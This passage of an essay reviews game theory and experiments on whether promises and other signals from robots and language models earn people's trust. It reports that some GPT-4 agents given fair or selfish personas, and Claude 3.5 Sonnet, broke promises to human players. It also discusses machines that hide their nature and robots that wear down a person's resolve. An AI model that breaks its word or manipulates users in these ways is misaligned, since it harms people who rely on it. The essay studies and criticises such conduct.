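**A trained disposition.** The nearest thing to moral force is a habit of acting in line with earlier statements, which developers can try to train into a model. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places lying costs between two extremes, cheap talk and verifiable information, which a speaker can withhold but not falsify. Training could move a machine some way from cheap talk towards verifiable information. How large the lying cost must be depends on the situation. According to Wolitzky, even a tiny one can help to favour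 the more informative equilibria over babbling where interests largely agree. In the trust game, it has no effect unless it exceeds 4, and it would have to exceed 40 if the stakes were ten times higher. A model that dependably keeps small promises may therefore not keep large ones. Player A also needs some evidence that the disposition exists and has survived the latest update.

**Reputation.** Suppose A plays repeatedly with the same machine and never trusts it again after a broken promise. Breaking one gains B 4 today and loses it 5 in every later round. If each round is followed by another with probability δ, keeping the promise pays when

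5δ / (1 − δ) > 4

which means that δ has to be above 4/9. The promise is then self-committing, but as Farrell and Rabin note about a similar deal between two firms, it is still not self-signalling. An operator that plans to take the 14 and disappear would make the same promise.

Copies of a model can share a reputation, which strengthens this incentive. If one copy breaks a promise to one user, the operator may lose the trust of thousands. A shared reputation also reduces the doubt that the die creates, because users can compare results. Out of 600 users, about 100 will get nothing if the machine always rolls, and all 600 will get nothing if it never rolls.

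Updates weaken the incentive again, because the record covers the old version and the new one may behave differently. If users judge each release anew, δ has to include the chance that the current version will still be in use next time, and a version about to be retired has no future trade to protect. The company's name outlasts its models, so users may be better off judging the company by whether it has kept its promises across several releases.

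**Fines and liability.** If a broken promise is detected with probability d and the operator then pays a penalty F, breaking it has an expected cost of dF, which must exceed 4 to deter it. If one broken promise in ten is detected, the penalty must be above 40, or above 90 if it is also to deter machines that cannot keep a promise from making one. The die makes detection harder. A guarantee like the one described earlier avoids this problem because the operator pays for every bad result, whatever the cause. If the operator has to pay A more than 4.80 each time, rolling becomes the better choice. Both approaches assume that the operator has the money and can influence what the machine does. An operator that cannot predict its chatbot's behaviour might restrict what the chatbot may promise, which would also help users.

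**Inspection.** In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced *program equilibrium*, in which each player submits a program that can read the other's program before it acts. In the prisoner's dilemma above, both partners could submit the instruction "if the other program is identical to this one, work hard; otherwise slack". Both programs then work hard, and each partner gets 7. A partner who secretly switches to a program that always slacks gets 6, because the other program then slacks too. Inspection therefore allows a deal that the partners could not secure by talking.

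In the trust game, only A needs to read the other player's program. If B's program contains the rule "after promising to roll, roll", and nothing else in it overrides the rule, A can safely go In. But A has to understand the program and know that the operator will run it. Burgess's Promise Theory assumes that no agent can see inside another, which is nearly true for most users of language models. A model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, and nobody can simply look up a rule about promises among them. Users can much more easily check something narrower, such as whether tomorrow's reminder has appeared in the calendar.

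### Why people keep promises, and what a machine could copy

Charness and Dufwenberg's experiment could not separate guilt about disappointing someone's expectations from a feeling of obligation to keep one's word, because making a promise also raises the other person's expectations.

*Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (Vanberg, 2008) tested whether people keep promises because they gave their word or because the other person expects them to. In Jena, 192 students chatted in pairs, and most of them promised to roll if they got the chance. A computer then chose one student in each pair to decide, and gave half of these deciders a new partner. The deciders knew about the switch and could read the new partner's earlier chat, but the partners did not know they had been switched. A new partner who had heard a promise from somebody else therefore expected about as much as the old one did. Deciders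 who had made a promise rolled 73 percent of the time for the person they had made it to, and 54 percent of the time for a new partner who had heard somebody else's promise. Yet their estimates of what the partner expected were not significantly different in the two cases. Somebody else's promise seems to have made almost no difference, since deciders rolled 52 percent of the time for new partners who had heard no promise.

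This is evidence that guilt is not the whole explanation, but Ederer and Stremitzer reply that people may care about expectations only when their own promise created them. In their experiment, after one player had made a promise and the other had agreed to play, chance determined whether the promiser was likely (5/6) or unlikely (1/6) to be able to keep it. Both players learned these odds, but only the promiser learned whether keeping the promise was possible. Promisers who could keep their word had therefore made the same promise to partners with high or low expectations. Players gave more when their partner's expectations were high, and this effect came mainly from those who had made a promise. The researchers estimate that slightly less than half of the players did not respond to guilt at all.

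Another possibility is that promises change nothing and cooperative people just make more of them. In an early draft, *Promises as Commitments*, Ismayilov and Potters (2012) replaced a random half of the B players' messages with blank sheets before they reached A. Among B players whose messages never arrived, 39 percent of those who had written a promise cooperated, compared with 11 percent of the rest. They took this as evidence that people feel bound by their own words. They later ran a control treatment in which B players could write messages but could not make promises, and cooperation was no lower. In the published version, *Why do promises affect trustworthiness, or do they?*, Ismayilov and Potters (2015) concluded instead that promises do not make people trustworthy.

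If that is right, a promise can still be informative because the untrustworthy make fewer of them, as in the Bayesian example. In the draft's data, 59 percent of B's rolled after a promise that reached A, compared with 45 percent after a message without a promise. These figures fall on either side of A's threshold of one half, though with only 54 pairs the difference could be chance. But selection cannot easily explain Vanberg's result, because the computer switched partners at random. Obligation, guilt and selection most likely each account for some kept promises.

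The three explanations suggest different machine designs. A machine built on guilt would do little for a user with low expectations of machines, and its operator could weaken the machine's obligations just by advising users to expect less.

A machine built on obligation would record its promises and keep them whatever the user expected. A user may get a promise from one copy of an assistant and deal with another copy, or a newer version, the next day. The switch in Vanberg's experiment created a similar situation, and people mostly acted as though someone else's earlier promise did not bind them. Designers should not copy people in this respect, so the recorded promises have to bind the whole service and not just the copy that made them.

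If selection makes promises informative, designers can achieve the same thing without giving the machine any motive. They can let the assistant say "I'll remind you" only when it has a working scheduler, and otherwise have it say that it can't. This reduces s to zero for that promise, at least where a missing scheduler is the only thing that could go wrong.

### When a promise benefits the person who hears it

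A listener who knows how often each message turns out to be true cannot lose on average by listening, because they can always ignore what they hear. Wolitzky accordingly notes that the listener prefers any informative equilibrium to babbling. Real users may misjudge these frequencies, so the condition for a benefit has to use the true ones. For each message m, let P(m) be how often the machine sends it. Compare what the user does after hearing m with what they would have done without any message, and value both choices at the rates at which machines that send m really keep their word. The signal benefits the user if

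Σ P(m) × [value of the choice made after m − value of the choice made without a message] > 0

If A would otherwise stay Out and goes In only after a promise, this sum reduces to

P(promise) × (10r − 5)

where r is the share of promising machines that roll. It is positive only if r is above 1/2. In the example with s = 0.4, it comes to a gain of 0.10 per encounter, and with s = 1 to a loss of 2. A's confidence in the machine affects whether A goes In, but it does not affect r.

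If A would have gone In anyway, a promise adds nothing, because it doesn't change any choice. The message that can help A is "I can't do that", which saves A 5 whenever it is true and A acts on it. Similarly, a user who already assumes an assistant can set reminders has more to gain from an honest refusal than from another promise.

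## Experiments in which a machine makes a promise

Experiments with people mostly test whether a machine's promise changes participants' behavior. The machine sends a message, and researchers record whether the participant then risks money. In some experiments, the machine's choice is unrelated to its message. These experiments can show whether people believe a promise, but not that anyone gains from believing it.

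### A robot gives its word

Cominelli and colleagues ran the trust game with 162 students in Pisa in 2019. Each student played once, as player A, alone in a room with one of three partners. For some, the partner was FACE, a humanoid robot with a woman's features, skin-like material and motors that can move its eyes, mouth and neck. For others, it was a box with a light and a loudspeaker. For the rest, it was the actress whose recorded voice both machines played. She wore the robot's hair and clothes and had instructions to keep her face still.

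The partner welcomed the student and then spoke one of eight messages, chosen at random, that players in Charness and Dufwenberg's experiment had written to each other. Four contained promises, such as "I will roll the dice," and the other four, which the researchers call empty, did not.

| Partner | Went In after an empty message | Went In after a promise |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robot | 76% (19 of 25) | 84% (21 of 25) |
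| Speaker box | 74% (23 of 31) | 79% (26 of 33) |
| Actress | 54% (14 of 26) | 68% (15 of 22) |

None of the three differences is statistically significant, but with each partner a larger share of students went In after a promise than after an empty message. Across all three partners, the shares were 78 percent and 68 percent. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size, but the groups were too small to rule out a real effect. The researchers planned for about 50 students per partner, enough to detect a difference of around 20 points between partners. With each group split by message, they could reliably detect only larger differences.

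Three of the four empty messages argued for going In, for instance by pointing out that the die would come up favourably five times in six. The fourth was just "Good luck!" The experiment therefore measured what a promise adds to an argument for going In. A promise might have a larger effect when compared with no message at all.

After the game, students rated how human their partner had seemed from 1 to 7, and an effect of promises did appear when the researchers compared students whose ratings were at or above the median with those below it. Of the students who gave the robot a high rating, all 10 who had heard a promise went In, compared with 11 of the 13 (85 percent) who had heard an empty message. Among students who rated the actress highly, 86 percent went In after a promise and 53 percent after an empty message. The box's promises made no difference to students who rated it highly.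 Cominelli and colleagues conclude that a robot's promise increases trust only among people who see the robot as very similar to a human.

For the robot, this conclusion rests on the two students who rated it highly, heard an empty message and stayed Out. If promises had no effect, both Outs among these 23 students would still have come after empty messages 31 percent of the time. The researchers' main test, which is one-sided (it checks for an effect in only one direction), gives a p-value of 0.097, and they call the evidence suggestive. They also report a p-value of 0.000 from a test that reshuffles the data, which is hard to reconcile with the 31 percent. The result for the actress is stronger, at about 7 percent by the same calculation. But the study was exploratory and not preregistered, and with this many subgroups a few differences should appear by chance.

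Students also gave their ratings after choosing, so someone who had just risked money on the robot may have been inclined to see it as more human. The message may have affected the ratings too, in which case the students who rated the robot highly after a promise were not comparable with those who rated it highly after an empty message. The robot's average rating was 3.5 out of 7, so a "high" rating was not necessarily very high.

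Comparing the three partners is a better test, because the researchers controlled how human each one was. The average rating rose from 2.6 for the box to 3.5 for the robot and 5.0 for the actress, but trust did not rise with it. 77 percent of students went In with the box, 80 percent with the robot and 60 percent with the actress. The actress was an odd choice to represent humans, since she was expressionless and dressed as a robot, and the researchers concede that her role had somewhat dehumanised her. Still, they say that their results "strongly support" making social robots more human in appearance and communication. The experiment gives little support for this even as a way of increasing trust, because students trusted the robot, with its realistic face, about as often as the box.

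### What the robot's promise was worth

Trusting the robot more would have helped the students only if it was trustworthy. The robot and the box ran the same software, which decided whether to roll based on a "mood". The researchers reset the mood to neutral before each student came in, and the software then adjusted it according to the student's behavior. After the student left the room, the machine rolled if the mood was positive, didn't roll if it was negative, and chose at random if it was neutral.

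Students knew that the machine would follow its own rules, but those rules did not depend on what it had said. A robot that had promised to roll was no more bound to do so than one that had said "Good luck!" Its words could matter only if a promise changed how the student behaved in front of the cameras.

In other words, the robot had no aversion to lying. A robot in a neutral mood rolled half the time. At that rate, A's expected payoff from going In was 5 euros, the same as from staying Out, so students who went In because of a promise would have neither gained nor lost on average. If the software had tended towards bad moods, trusting the same promise in the same voice would have cost them money.

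If people do judge a partner's aversion to lying by how human it seems, the students who found the robot most human were the most mistaken about its aversion to lying, and a more human face might only have misled more students.

### Talk over many rounds

A promise to cooperate can be self-committing when the same two players meet repeatedly, because a machine that breaks its promise may lose its partner's cooperation later.

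In *Cooperating with machines*, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018) compared 25 algorithms for playing repeated games. The best of them, S++, learned to cooperate with copies of itself, but when it played with people, both sides cooperated in fewer than 30 percent of rounds. People did not consistently cooperate with each other either. The researchers then built S#, a version that could talk. S# switches between strategies, each of which comes with sentences from a fixed list that describe what it is doing. It also takes its partner's proposals into account when choosing a strategy.

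In the last of their studies, 66 people played three repeated games through a screen that hid their partner's identity. Letting players send messages doubled the share of rounds in which both cooperated, whether people were paired with each other or with S#. A follow-up, *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*, notes that S# often fails to win people's cooperation when it cannot talk.

Unlike the robot in Pisa, S# said things related to what it was about to do. But the study cannot isolate the effect of promises, because S# also took account of what its partner said. It also cannot show whether people believe a *machine*, because many participants could not tell S# from a person.

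*Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) reports an experiment in Britain in which 234 participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, knowing whether they were playing with a person or the language model GPT-5.2. Each player got 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if neither did. If only one cooperated, that player got nothing and the other got 37. After every round there was an 80 percent chance of another. Each participant played seven games, and those playing with GPT-5.2 had a new copy each game, with no memory of earlier ones. Some could chat freely with the model before the first round, some before every round, and some not at all. A fourth group chatted and played with other participants.

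| Partner | Chat | Participants | Rounds in which the participant cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 54 | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before the first round | 72 | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before every round | 54 | 85% |
| Another person | Before every round | 54 | 76% |

One conversation produced almost the whole effect, and further ones added less than a percentage point. Anwar and Georgalos think this is because there was little left to talk about. GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation about nine times in ten or more in every group, and when cooperation broke down, the person had usually defected first. Between people, later conversations help repair a broken agreement.

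Participants who could not chat with GPT-5.2 trusted it too little, and talking to it corrected the mistake. GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round of at least 98 percent of their games, but they did so in only 50 to 65 percent. Over five rounds, the average length of a game, someone who always cooperates with a cooperative partner earns 150 points. Someone who always defects earns 105, with 37 in the first round and 17 in each of the others once the partner starts defecting too. The difference was worth £3.60 at the experiment's exchange rate.

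The conversation helped them because GPT-5.2 was cooperative. Subtracting the figures for human speakers from those for all speakers implies that GPT-5.2 promised to cooperate in about 98 percent of the chats before the first round. In terms of the Bayesian example, nearly every copy made the promise, so hearing it could not help anyone pick out a trustworthy copy. People could still learn something from it about GPT-5.2 in general. But a model that planned to defect could have typed the same words, and these participants had no way to check.

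The promise may not have been what persuaded participants, either. By the same subtraction, GPT-5.2 threatened to punish defection in about 95 percent of those chats, so participants generally received a threat along with the promise, and either might have been enough. Anwar and Georgalos also found that players followed through on conditional offers to cooperate in 94 to 98 percent of cases but carried out only half of their threats to punish. These figures combine people with GPT-5.2, so they don't measure how dependable the machine was on its own.

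People also seem to have watched the machine less closely than they watched each other when they could chat before every round. Anwar and Georgalos estimate that 40 percent of those playing with another person used tit-for-tat, copying their partner's last move, while none of those playing with GPT-5.2 did. They estimate that 40 percent of those playing with GPT-5.2 cooperated whatever it did, compared with 15 percent of those playing with a person. The estimates are rough, because the two strategies look identical until somebody defects, and few rounds followed a defection. If they are right, these participants would have been easy to exploit if a later version of the model had stopped keeping its promises.

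The 8-point advantage over a human partner is less certain than the effect of talking. It is on the edge of statistical significance and shrinks to 3 points in the last three games. Pairs of people also had only 40 seconds to chat each time, compared with 120 seconds for people talking to GPT-5.2. The participants who could not chat and those with human partners were at a different university from the rest. That probably doesn't explain the 35-point effect of talking, but it could explain much of the 8-point advantage. The experiment supports the weaker claim that, once they could talk, people cooperated with the machine at least about as much as with each other.

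### Partners who never meet again

When two players won't meet again, neither has a selfish reason to keep a promise. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) studied this case in *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, with 1,152 students in China. Each student played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner each round. Players got 70 points each if both cooperated and 40 each if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 80 and the other got 10. Before choosing, each player sent two messages to the other.

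The machine partners ran on GPT-4 and had one of three personas, which the researchers set with a short paragraph of instructions. The cooperative agent cared about both players' payoffs, and the selfish agent only about its own. The fair agent cared about both but put itself first. None of the instructions mentioned making, keeping or breaking promises. These are the results for students who knew whether their partner was a person or a machine:

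| Partner | Conversations that ended in an agreement to cooperate | Partner broke its promise | Student broke theirs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another student | 76% | 45% | 45% |
| Fair agent | 88% | 10% | 57% |
| Cooperative agent | 81% | 0% | 68% |
| Selfish agent | 80% | 72% | 79% |

Students cooperated with fair agents almost as often as with other students. Their cooperation rate was 13 percentage points lower with cooperative agents, which never broke a promise, than with fair ones. Wang and colleagues find it ironic that students cooperated more with the agents that were willing to break agreements when necessary. For several reasons, the experiment does not support designing machines to break their word now and then.

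Believing a promise has a different effect in a one-off prisoner's dilemma than in the trust game. In the trust game, player A goes In if B seems likely to keep its word. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who is certain that the partner will cooperate gets 70 by cooperating and 80 by defecting. The students rated the cooperative agents as more trustworthy than the fair ones, by 2.4 to 1.5 on a scale from −3 to 3. They seem to have believed the cooperative agents' promises and taken advantage of them. Their low rate of cooperation is evidence about how much they minded exploiting a machine, but it is little evidence about whether the machine's promises were credible.

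The researchers also varied the agents' personas, not how often they broke promises. A persona affects everything an agent says, and the fair agents were better at reaching agreements in the first place. To measure the effect of broken promises, an experimenter would have to choose at random which of a set of identical agents break their word. Wang and colleagues fit a curve in which people cooperate most with agents that break a few promises, but the curve largely reflects the differences between the three groups, because how often an agent broke its promises depended mostly on its persona.

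Experts who read the fair agents' reasoning mostly attributed their broken promises to caution about risk or a dislike of unequal outcomes. The agents apparently agreed to cooperate, then came to doubt that the student would. If students were responding to this wariness, an agent could get the same result honestly by declining to promise whenever it had doubts.

The study also did not randomly assign students to agents. The fair agents' sessions took place in Xi'an in March, and the other sessions in the table took place in Kunming in April and May. In one of the two fair-agent sessions, the students' average age was 25 and 78 percent were women, compared with 21 and 62 percent in the cooperative agents' sessions.

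The advantage of the fair agents also mostly disappeared in a parallel set of sessions, where students knew only that their partner might be a person or a machine. The fair agents broke 13 percent of their promises and the cooperative agents almost none, but students cooperated with the fair agents only 4 percentage points more often, which is far from statistically significant. If occasionally breaking promises made people more cooperative, it should have done so in these sessions too.

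Even if breaking promises did increase cooperation, people would not necessarily be better off. Students who reached an agreement with a cooperative agent then earned about 77 points on average, because the agent always cooperated and most of the students did not. With a fair agent they earned about 71, assuming that its broken promises were unrelated to what the student chose. The cooperative agents themselves scored about 29 points and the fair ones about 38, so an operator might prefer the fair agent while users might prefer the cooperative one.

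The selfish agents talked their partners into agreements as often as people did, then broke 72 percent of those agreements. Students could expect about 27 points if they kept an agreement with a selfish agent and about 51 if they broke it. Most broke it, presumably because they had seen how earlier rounds turned out. A user meeting such an agent for the first time would not have that experience.

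Anwar and Georgalos summarise two other studies. Niszczota, Grzegorczyk and Pastukhov (2025) found that communication makes people cooperate more with language models even in one-off games, so the effect does not depend entirely on people expecting future rounds. Bogliacino, Buonanno and colleagues (2023) compared AI-generated promises with human communication. The AI-generated promises were more frequent, but people believed each one less, and overall trust and efficiency were about the same. A careful listener should respond in roughly this way when promises become more common but their senders do not become more trustworthy.

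### The machine penalty and the effect of disclosure

People often cooperate less with a machine than with a person in the same situation. Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff (2024), in *The moral psychology of artificial intelligence*, call this the machine penalty. It also occurs outside laboratories. According to Wang and colleagues, drivers at junctions are more likely to refuse right of way to a self-driving car than to another driver.

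The largest experiment here to find a penalty involved no conversation. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, had 2,905 people play five one-off games online. In some cases ChatGPT made the decision for the other player, who still received the money. When participants knew this, 62 percent trusted their partner in a trust game, compared with 74 percent when the partner made the decision. Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma was 49 percent, compared with 56 percent. The other three games showed the same pattern.

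A real person received the payoff, so participants could not excuse themselves by saying that a machine has no use for money. The design may have exaggerated the penalty somewhat, because participants stated side by side what they would do with a person and with the AI, which invites contrast.

People might cooperate less with a machine because they expect less of it or because they care less about how it fares. Dvorak and colleagues found signs of both. Participants thought the AI was less trustworthy and less cooperative than people, and they were less concerned about equality when the AI made the decision. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) found mainly the second. Anwar and Georgalos report that its participants expected an AI to be as cooperative as a person, but cooperated with it less and felt less guilty about exploiting it.

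A promise can raise someone's expectations of a machine, but it gives them no reason to be kind to it. Higher expectations may be enough to make people cooperate in a trust game, or in a repeated game where cooperation pays. This could explain why conversation was enough to produce cooperation in Anwar and Georgalos's repeated game, while the cooperative agents in Wang and colleagues' one-off games kept every promise and still lost out.

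The penalty also depends on people knowing, rather than just suspecting, that they are dealing with a machine. In some of Dvorak and colleagues' sessions, players could hand their decision to ChatGPT without their partners finding out. They did so 41 percent of the time, slightly more often than when their partners would know (38 percent). Their partners expected them to do this often, yet behaved much as they did towards people, with no drop in cooperation.

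A company could therefore get more cooperation by not telling people that they are dealing with a machine. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) make this point in the title of their paper, *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*. Wang and colleagues cite it as evidence that concealing a machine's nature can narrow the gap, but object that this is less transparent and can be deceptive.

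Disclosure laws aside, whether it harms people to hide that their partner is a machine depends on what the machine does next. In a game where both sides gain by cooperating, people who don't know that their partner is a machine may cooperate more and be better off for it. But someone who thinks a promise came from a human will also assume human reasons for keeping it, such as guilt or a dislike of lying. If the machine has nothing else that makes it keep its promises, that person will trust it too much. It would be safer to tell people that their partner is a machine and give them evidence of how often it keeps its word.

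Telling people that they are dealing with a machine does not always reduce their trust. Oksanen, Savela and colleagues (2020), in *Trust Toward Robots and Artificial Intelligence*, asked 1,077 Americans how much of $1,000 they would send to an opponent in a trust game. Describing the opponent as a robot or an AI made no difference. The most trusted opponent was a robot called jdrx894, and people offered more to opponents with that name than to opponents called Michael. The money and the opponent were both imaginary, though, so people could be generous without losing any money.

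### Why the findings differ

The studies differ in so many respects that they barely contradict each other.

| Study | Game | Could the machine talk? | Behaviour towards the machine, compared with a human partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dvorak and colleagues | Five one-off games | No | Less trusting and less cooperative |
| Oksanen and colleagues | Imaginary trust game | No | No less trusting than towards an opponent with only a name |
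| Cominelli and colleagues | One-off trust game | One recorded message | More trusting than towards the actress |
| Wang and colleagues | One-off prisoner's dilemmas | Two messages | About as cooperative with fair agents, less so with the others |
| Crandall and colleagues | Three repeated games | Preset sentences | About as cooperative, with the partner's identity hidden |
| Anwar and Georgalos | Repeated prisoner's dilemma | Free chat | At least about as cooperative |

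The prospect of future rounds probably matters a good deal. In a repeated game, a person who doesn't care about the machine can still do well by cooperating with it. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, a player always earns less by cooperating than by defecting, so the result depends more on whether people feel they owe the machine anything.

Talk also matters, but only Anwar and Georgalos measured its effect in a repeated game on people who knew their partner was a machine. They had no group of human pairs who could not talk, so their experiment cannot show that conversation removed a penalty, since there may have been none without it. People cooperated with silent GPT-5.2 in 49 percent of rounds. In an earlier experiment, people playing each other without talking cooperated in 26 percent of rounds, but random errors in that game made cooperation riskier.

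The people that machines are compared with also vary. Some comparisons set a low standard, such as comparing a robot with an actress whose face is frozen, or a language model with students who break 45 percent of their promises to each other. A machine can therefore match human cooperation in one study and fall short in another because the people were different.

Finally, the results depend on the model. Wang and colleagues also gave several models the same "fair" persona and had each model play against itself. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke its promises more often than GPT-4 did. In *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026) asked 20 models to predict what share of the money a player would repay in a trust game, and the answers varied widely. GPT-5.2 predicted less than the 37 percent that people repay on average, even though it was a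 highly cooperative partner in Anwar and Georgalos's study. A model's predictions about other players are evidently a poor guide to its own behavior. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are also no longer the newest models, so their successors may keep promises at different rates.

None of these experiments had people hear identical promises from machines that differed only in whether they would keep them. Wang and colleagues come closest. Their students rated the selfish agents as the least trustworthy and the cooperative ones as the most, but they did so after ten rounds of seeing what the agents did. These experiments did not test whether people can tell a good promise from an empty one before acting on it, which is what a user has to do when an assistant says "I'll remind you tomorrow".

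## Experiments on other signals: effort, gaze, confidence and warmth

People deciding whether to rely on a machine may consider signals other than its promises. A robot may make eye contact or seem to be trying hard, and a chatbot may sound kind or confident. Any of these signals might raise trust, regardless of how the machine then behaves. As with promises, they help people decide only if reliable machines show them more often than unreliable ones.

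### Signs of commitment without a promise

Michael and Salice propose six features that might make people sense a commitment between themselves and a robot even though nobody has promised anything.

| Feature | What a robot could do | What they offer in support |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Build up a record of doing its part | People make riskier investments with a partner after hearing good things about them |
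| Emotion | Show frustration when the person's efforts fail | People feel for a dinosaur robot when they see pictures of someone torturing it |
| Eye contact | Look at the person before they start | Four-year-olds were far more likely to try for a prize that needed a partner's help if the two had made eye contact |
| Predictable movement | Move less efficiently so that its goal is easier to guess | People do this for each other |
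| Coordination | Form a chain with the person instead of working alongside | Two people who form a chain to clear away sand create a greater sense of commitment than two who work separately |
| Mutual support | Change its own part of the plan when the person needs help | The museum guide Rackham, as an example of what is feasible |

Most of this evidence comes from people dealing with other people, so in 2016 the list was a set of ideas for roboticists to try. Some of the findings suggest that people don't always use such signals wisely. In one trust game, gossip about a partner swayed players even when they could have checked how the partner had behaved. In another experiment, participants saw pictures of faces looking left or right just before an object appeared. Some faces reliably looked towards the object, while others reliably looked the wrong way. Participants rated the misleading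 faces as less trustworthy but followed their gaze just as much.

A robot may be able to use gaze without a human face. Young children followed the "gaze" of a robot that had only a front and a back, as long as it responded to what they did.

### A robot that seems to make an effort

*The Perception of a Robot Partner's Effort Elicits a Sense of Commitment*, by Székely, Powell and colleagues, tested whether people stick with a task longer when a robot seems to have put effort into it. At the University of Warwick, 26 participants played Snake, a computer game in which a snake moves around the screen eating apples. The participant steered left and right, and a partner steered up and down. The researchers told participants that the partner was iCub, a humanoid robot in Genoa, and showed them videos of it practising, but an algorithm made the partner's moves.

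Before each round, the robot supposedly had to unlock the game by solving a captcha, the distorted text that websites use to keep bots out. Easy captchas had 3 characters and took the robot 4 to 8 seconds, while hard ones had 12 characters and took 16 to 20 seconds. During the round, the apples appeared more and more slowly, which made the game increasingly boring, and the participant decided when to end it. Nobody earned anything for collecting apples.

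Participants played for an average of 84 seconds after a hard captcha and 74 seconds after an easy one. The difference was statistically significant and didn't shrink as the experiment went on. The researchers excluded six other people who had not finished enough rounds within the hour, some of whom may have been among the most persistent.

A simpler explanation is that people who have waited 18 seconds for a round to start may play longer to make the wait worthwhile. An earlier experiment by two of the researchers counts against this. Participants played the same game but knew that their partner was an algorithm, and its apparent effort had no significant effect. But these were separate experiments, and an effect of the same size can easily be significant in one small sample but not in another.

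The robot's effort in this study was simulated. There were no captchas to solve, and a pre-programmed animation of stars filling a box was enough to keep people playing. A person's effort on a tedious job is some evidence that they care about the result, because they could have spent the time on something else, but a machine can give the same impression with a progress bar.

### Tidying up with iCub

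In *Spatiotemporal Coordination Supports a Sense of Commitment in Human-Robot Interaction*, Vignolo, Sciutti and colleagues showed 240 people online a video of iCub and a man called John clearing toys from a table into a container. In one version, John handed each toy to the robot, which dropped it in. In the other, the two worked side by side. Viewers then imagined themselves in John's place and answered three questions, with higher scores meaning more commitment.

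| Question | Scale | Average, working as a chain | Average, side by side |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long would you keep helping? | 1 to 5 | 3.36 | 3.07 |
| How long would you wait if the robot had to recalibrate? | 1 to 6 | 3.31 | 3.01 |
| How unlikely is it that you would answer your phone? | 1 to 4 | 1.47 | 1.45 |

None of these differences is statistically significant, despite the paper's title. However, viewers who perceived more coordination also reported more commitment. Each extra point of perceived coordination, on a five-point scale, was associated with about a third of a point more on the questions about helping and waiting.

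That link might not be causal, because people who like robots may both see more coordination and feel more patient. But it is consistent with a small real effect. Working as a chain raised perceived coordination by 0.8 points. If each point added 0.32 to viewers' commitment, the chain should have raised their answers by about 0.26, close to the actual differences of 0.29 and 0.30. Reliably detecting an effect of that size would have required several hundred people in each group. So the study doesn't show that coordination increases commitment, but it isn't good evidence against the idea either.

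Coordination may even discourage some people. Viewers who felt least close to the robot beforehand tended to say they would help for less time when the two worked as a chain.

### Who benefits when a person feels bound

These signals can also make the person feel committed to the robot. Powell and Michael, in *Feeling committed to a robot*, distinguish this from trust. Trust concerns what the partner will do, so someone can trust a robot completely and still leave in the middle of a shared task, while a sense of commitment gives them a reason to stay.

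The benefit is easiest to see in health care, where patients who feel answerable to a robot might keep up tedious physiotherapy after breaking a leg, or keep taking their medication. Powell and Michael also imagine a driver who stops watching the road because her car's cruise control works so well. She might stay alert if she felt that she and the car were doing a job together. These examples are conjectures, and the closest experimental evidence is that people played a dull game for ten seconds longer.

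In another of their examples, the benefit can go to someone else. Jack asks a shop's robot for a sweater, but it reaches for the wrong part of the shelf because an employee has moved the stock. Jack can see the sweaters and is tempted to go to another shop. If the robot had made him feel committed, he might stay, which would be good for the shop, but he might have done better to leave.

Powell and Michael also acknowledge a risk of harm. They cite a study in which people were more willing to throw books into a rubbish bin at a robot's request when it was in the room than when it appeared on a screen. In another study, people followed a robot during a fire evacuation even though they had just watched it make navigation errors. Neither study measured a sense of commitment, but Powell and Michael infer that strengthening it could lead people to act against their own interests, and that this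 would be most serious in military or rescue work.

They also suggest building robots that monitor a person's commitment, for example from their gaze or tone of voice, and send stronger signals when it drops. This could be very useful to a patient who has asked for help sticking to an exercise programme, but it would also be a way of wearing down someone who is trying to leave a shop or end a conversation. A lot depends on whose goal the monitoring serves and whether the person would still want it if they knew how it worked.

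A good goal can stop being good when circumstances change. A patient who feels they owe it to the robot to take their pills may keep taking them even when they should go back to the doctor about side effects. A robot meant to benefit the patient would therefore need to make it easy to stop.

### Sounding unsure

A chatbot has no gaze or movements, but it can say how confident it is. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the system began its answers with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but...", participants had less confidence in it, agreed with it less often and gave more accurate answers themselves. An exploratory analysis suggests that their accuracy improved because they accepted fewer of the system's wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal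 hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

Word choice can greatly affect how often people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists how often they did so for different opening phrases.

| Opening words | Share who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
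| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The gap between 4 and 96 percent is far too large for that. People relied less on "I'm pretty sure" than on "I would answer", which expresses no particular confidence, perhaps because "pretty sure" reminds them that the answer could be wrong.

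A few words that change people's reliance on a machine this much can do harm as easily as good. Whether hedging helps depends on which answers are hedged. Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions, gets 70 right and hedges on 30. If it hedges on 20 of its 30 wrong answers and 10 of its right ones, 86 percent of its unhedged answers are right, compared with 33 percent of its hedged ones. A user who checks only the hedged answers will catch two thirds of the errors. If the assistant instead hedges on 30 answers at random, about 70 percent of both hedged and unhedged answers will be right, and the same user will miss about 21 of the 30 errors.

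Microsoft's design guidance recommends first-person hedges, citing this experiment by Kim and colleagues. It also warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and tells designers to test them with a system's actual users.

### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

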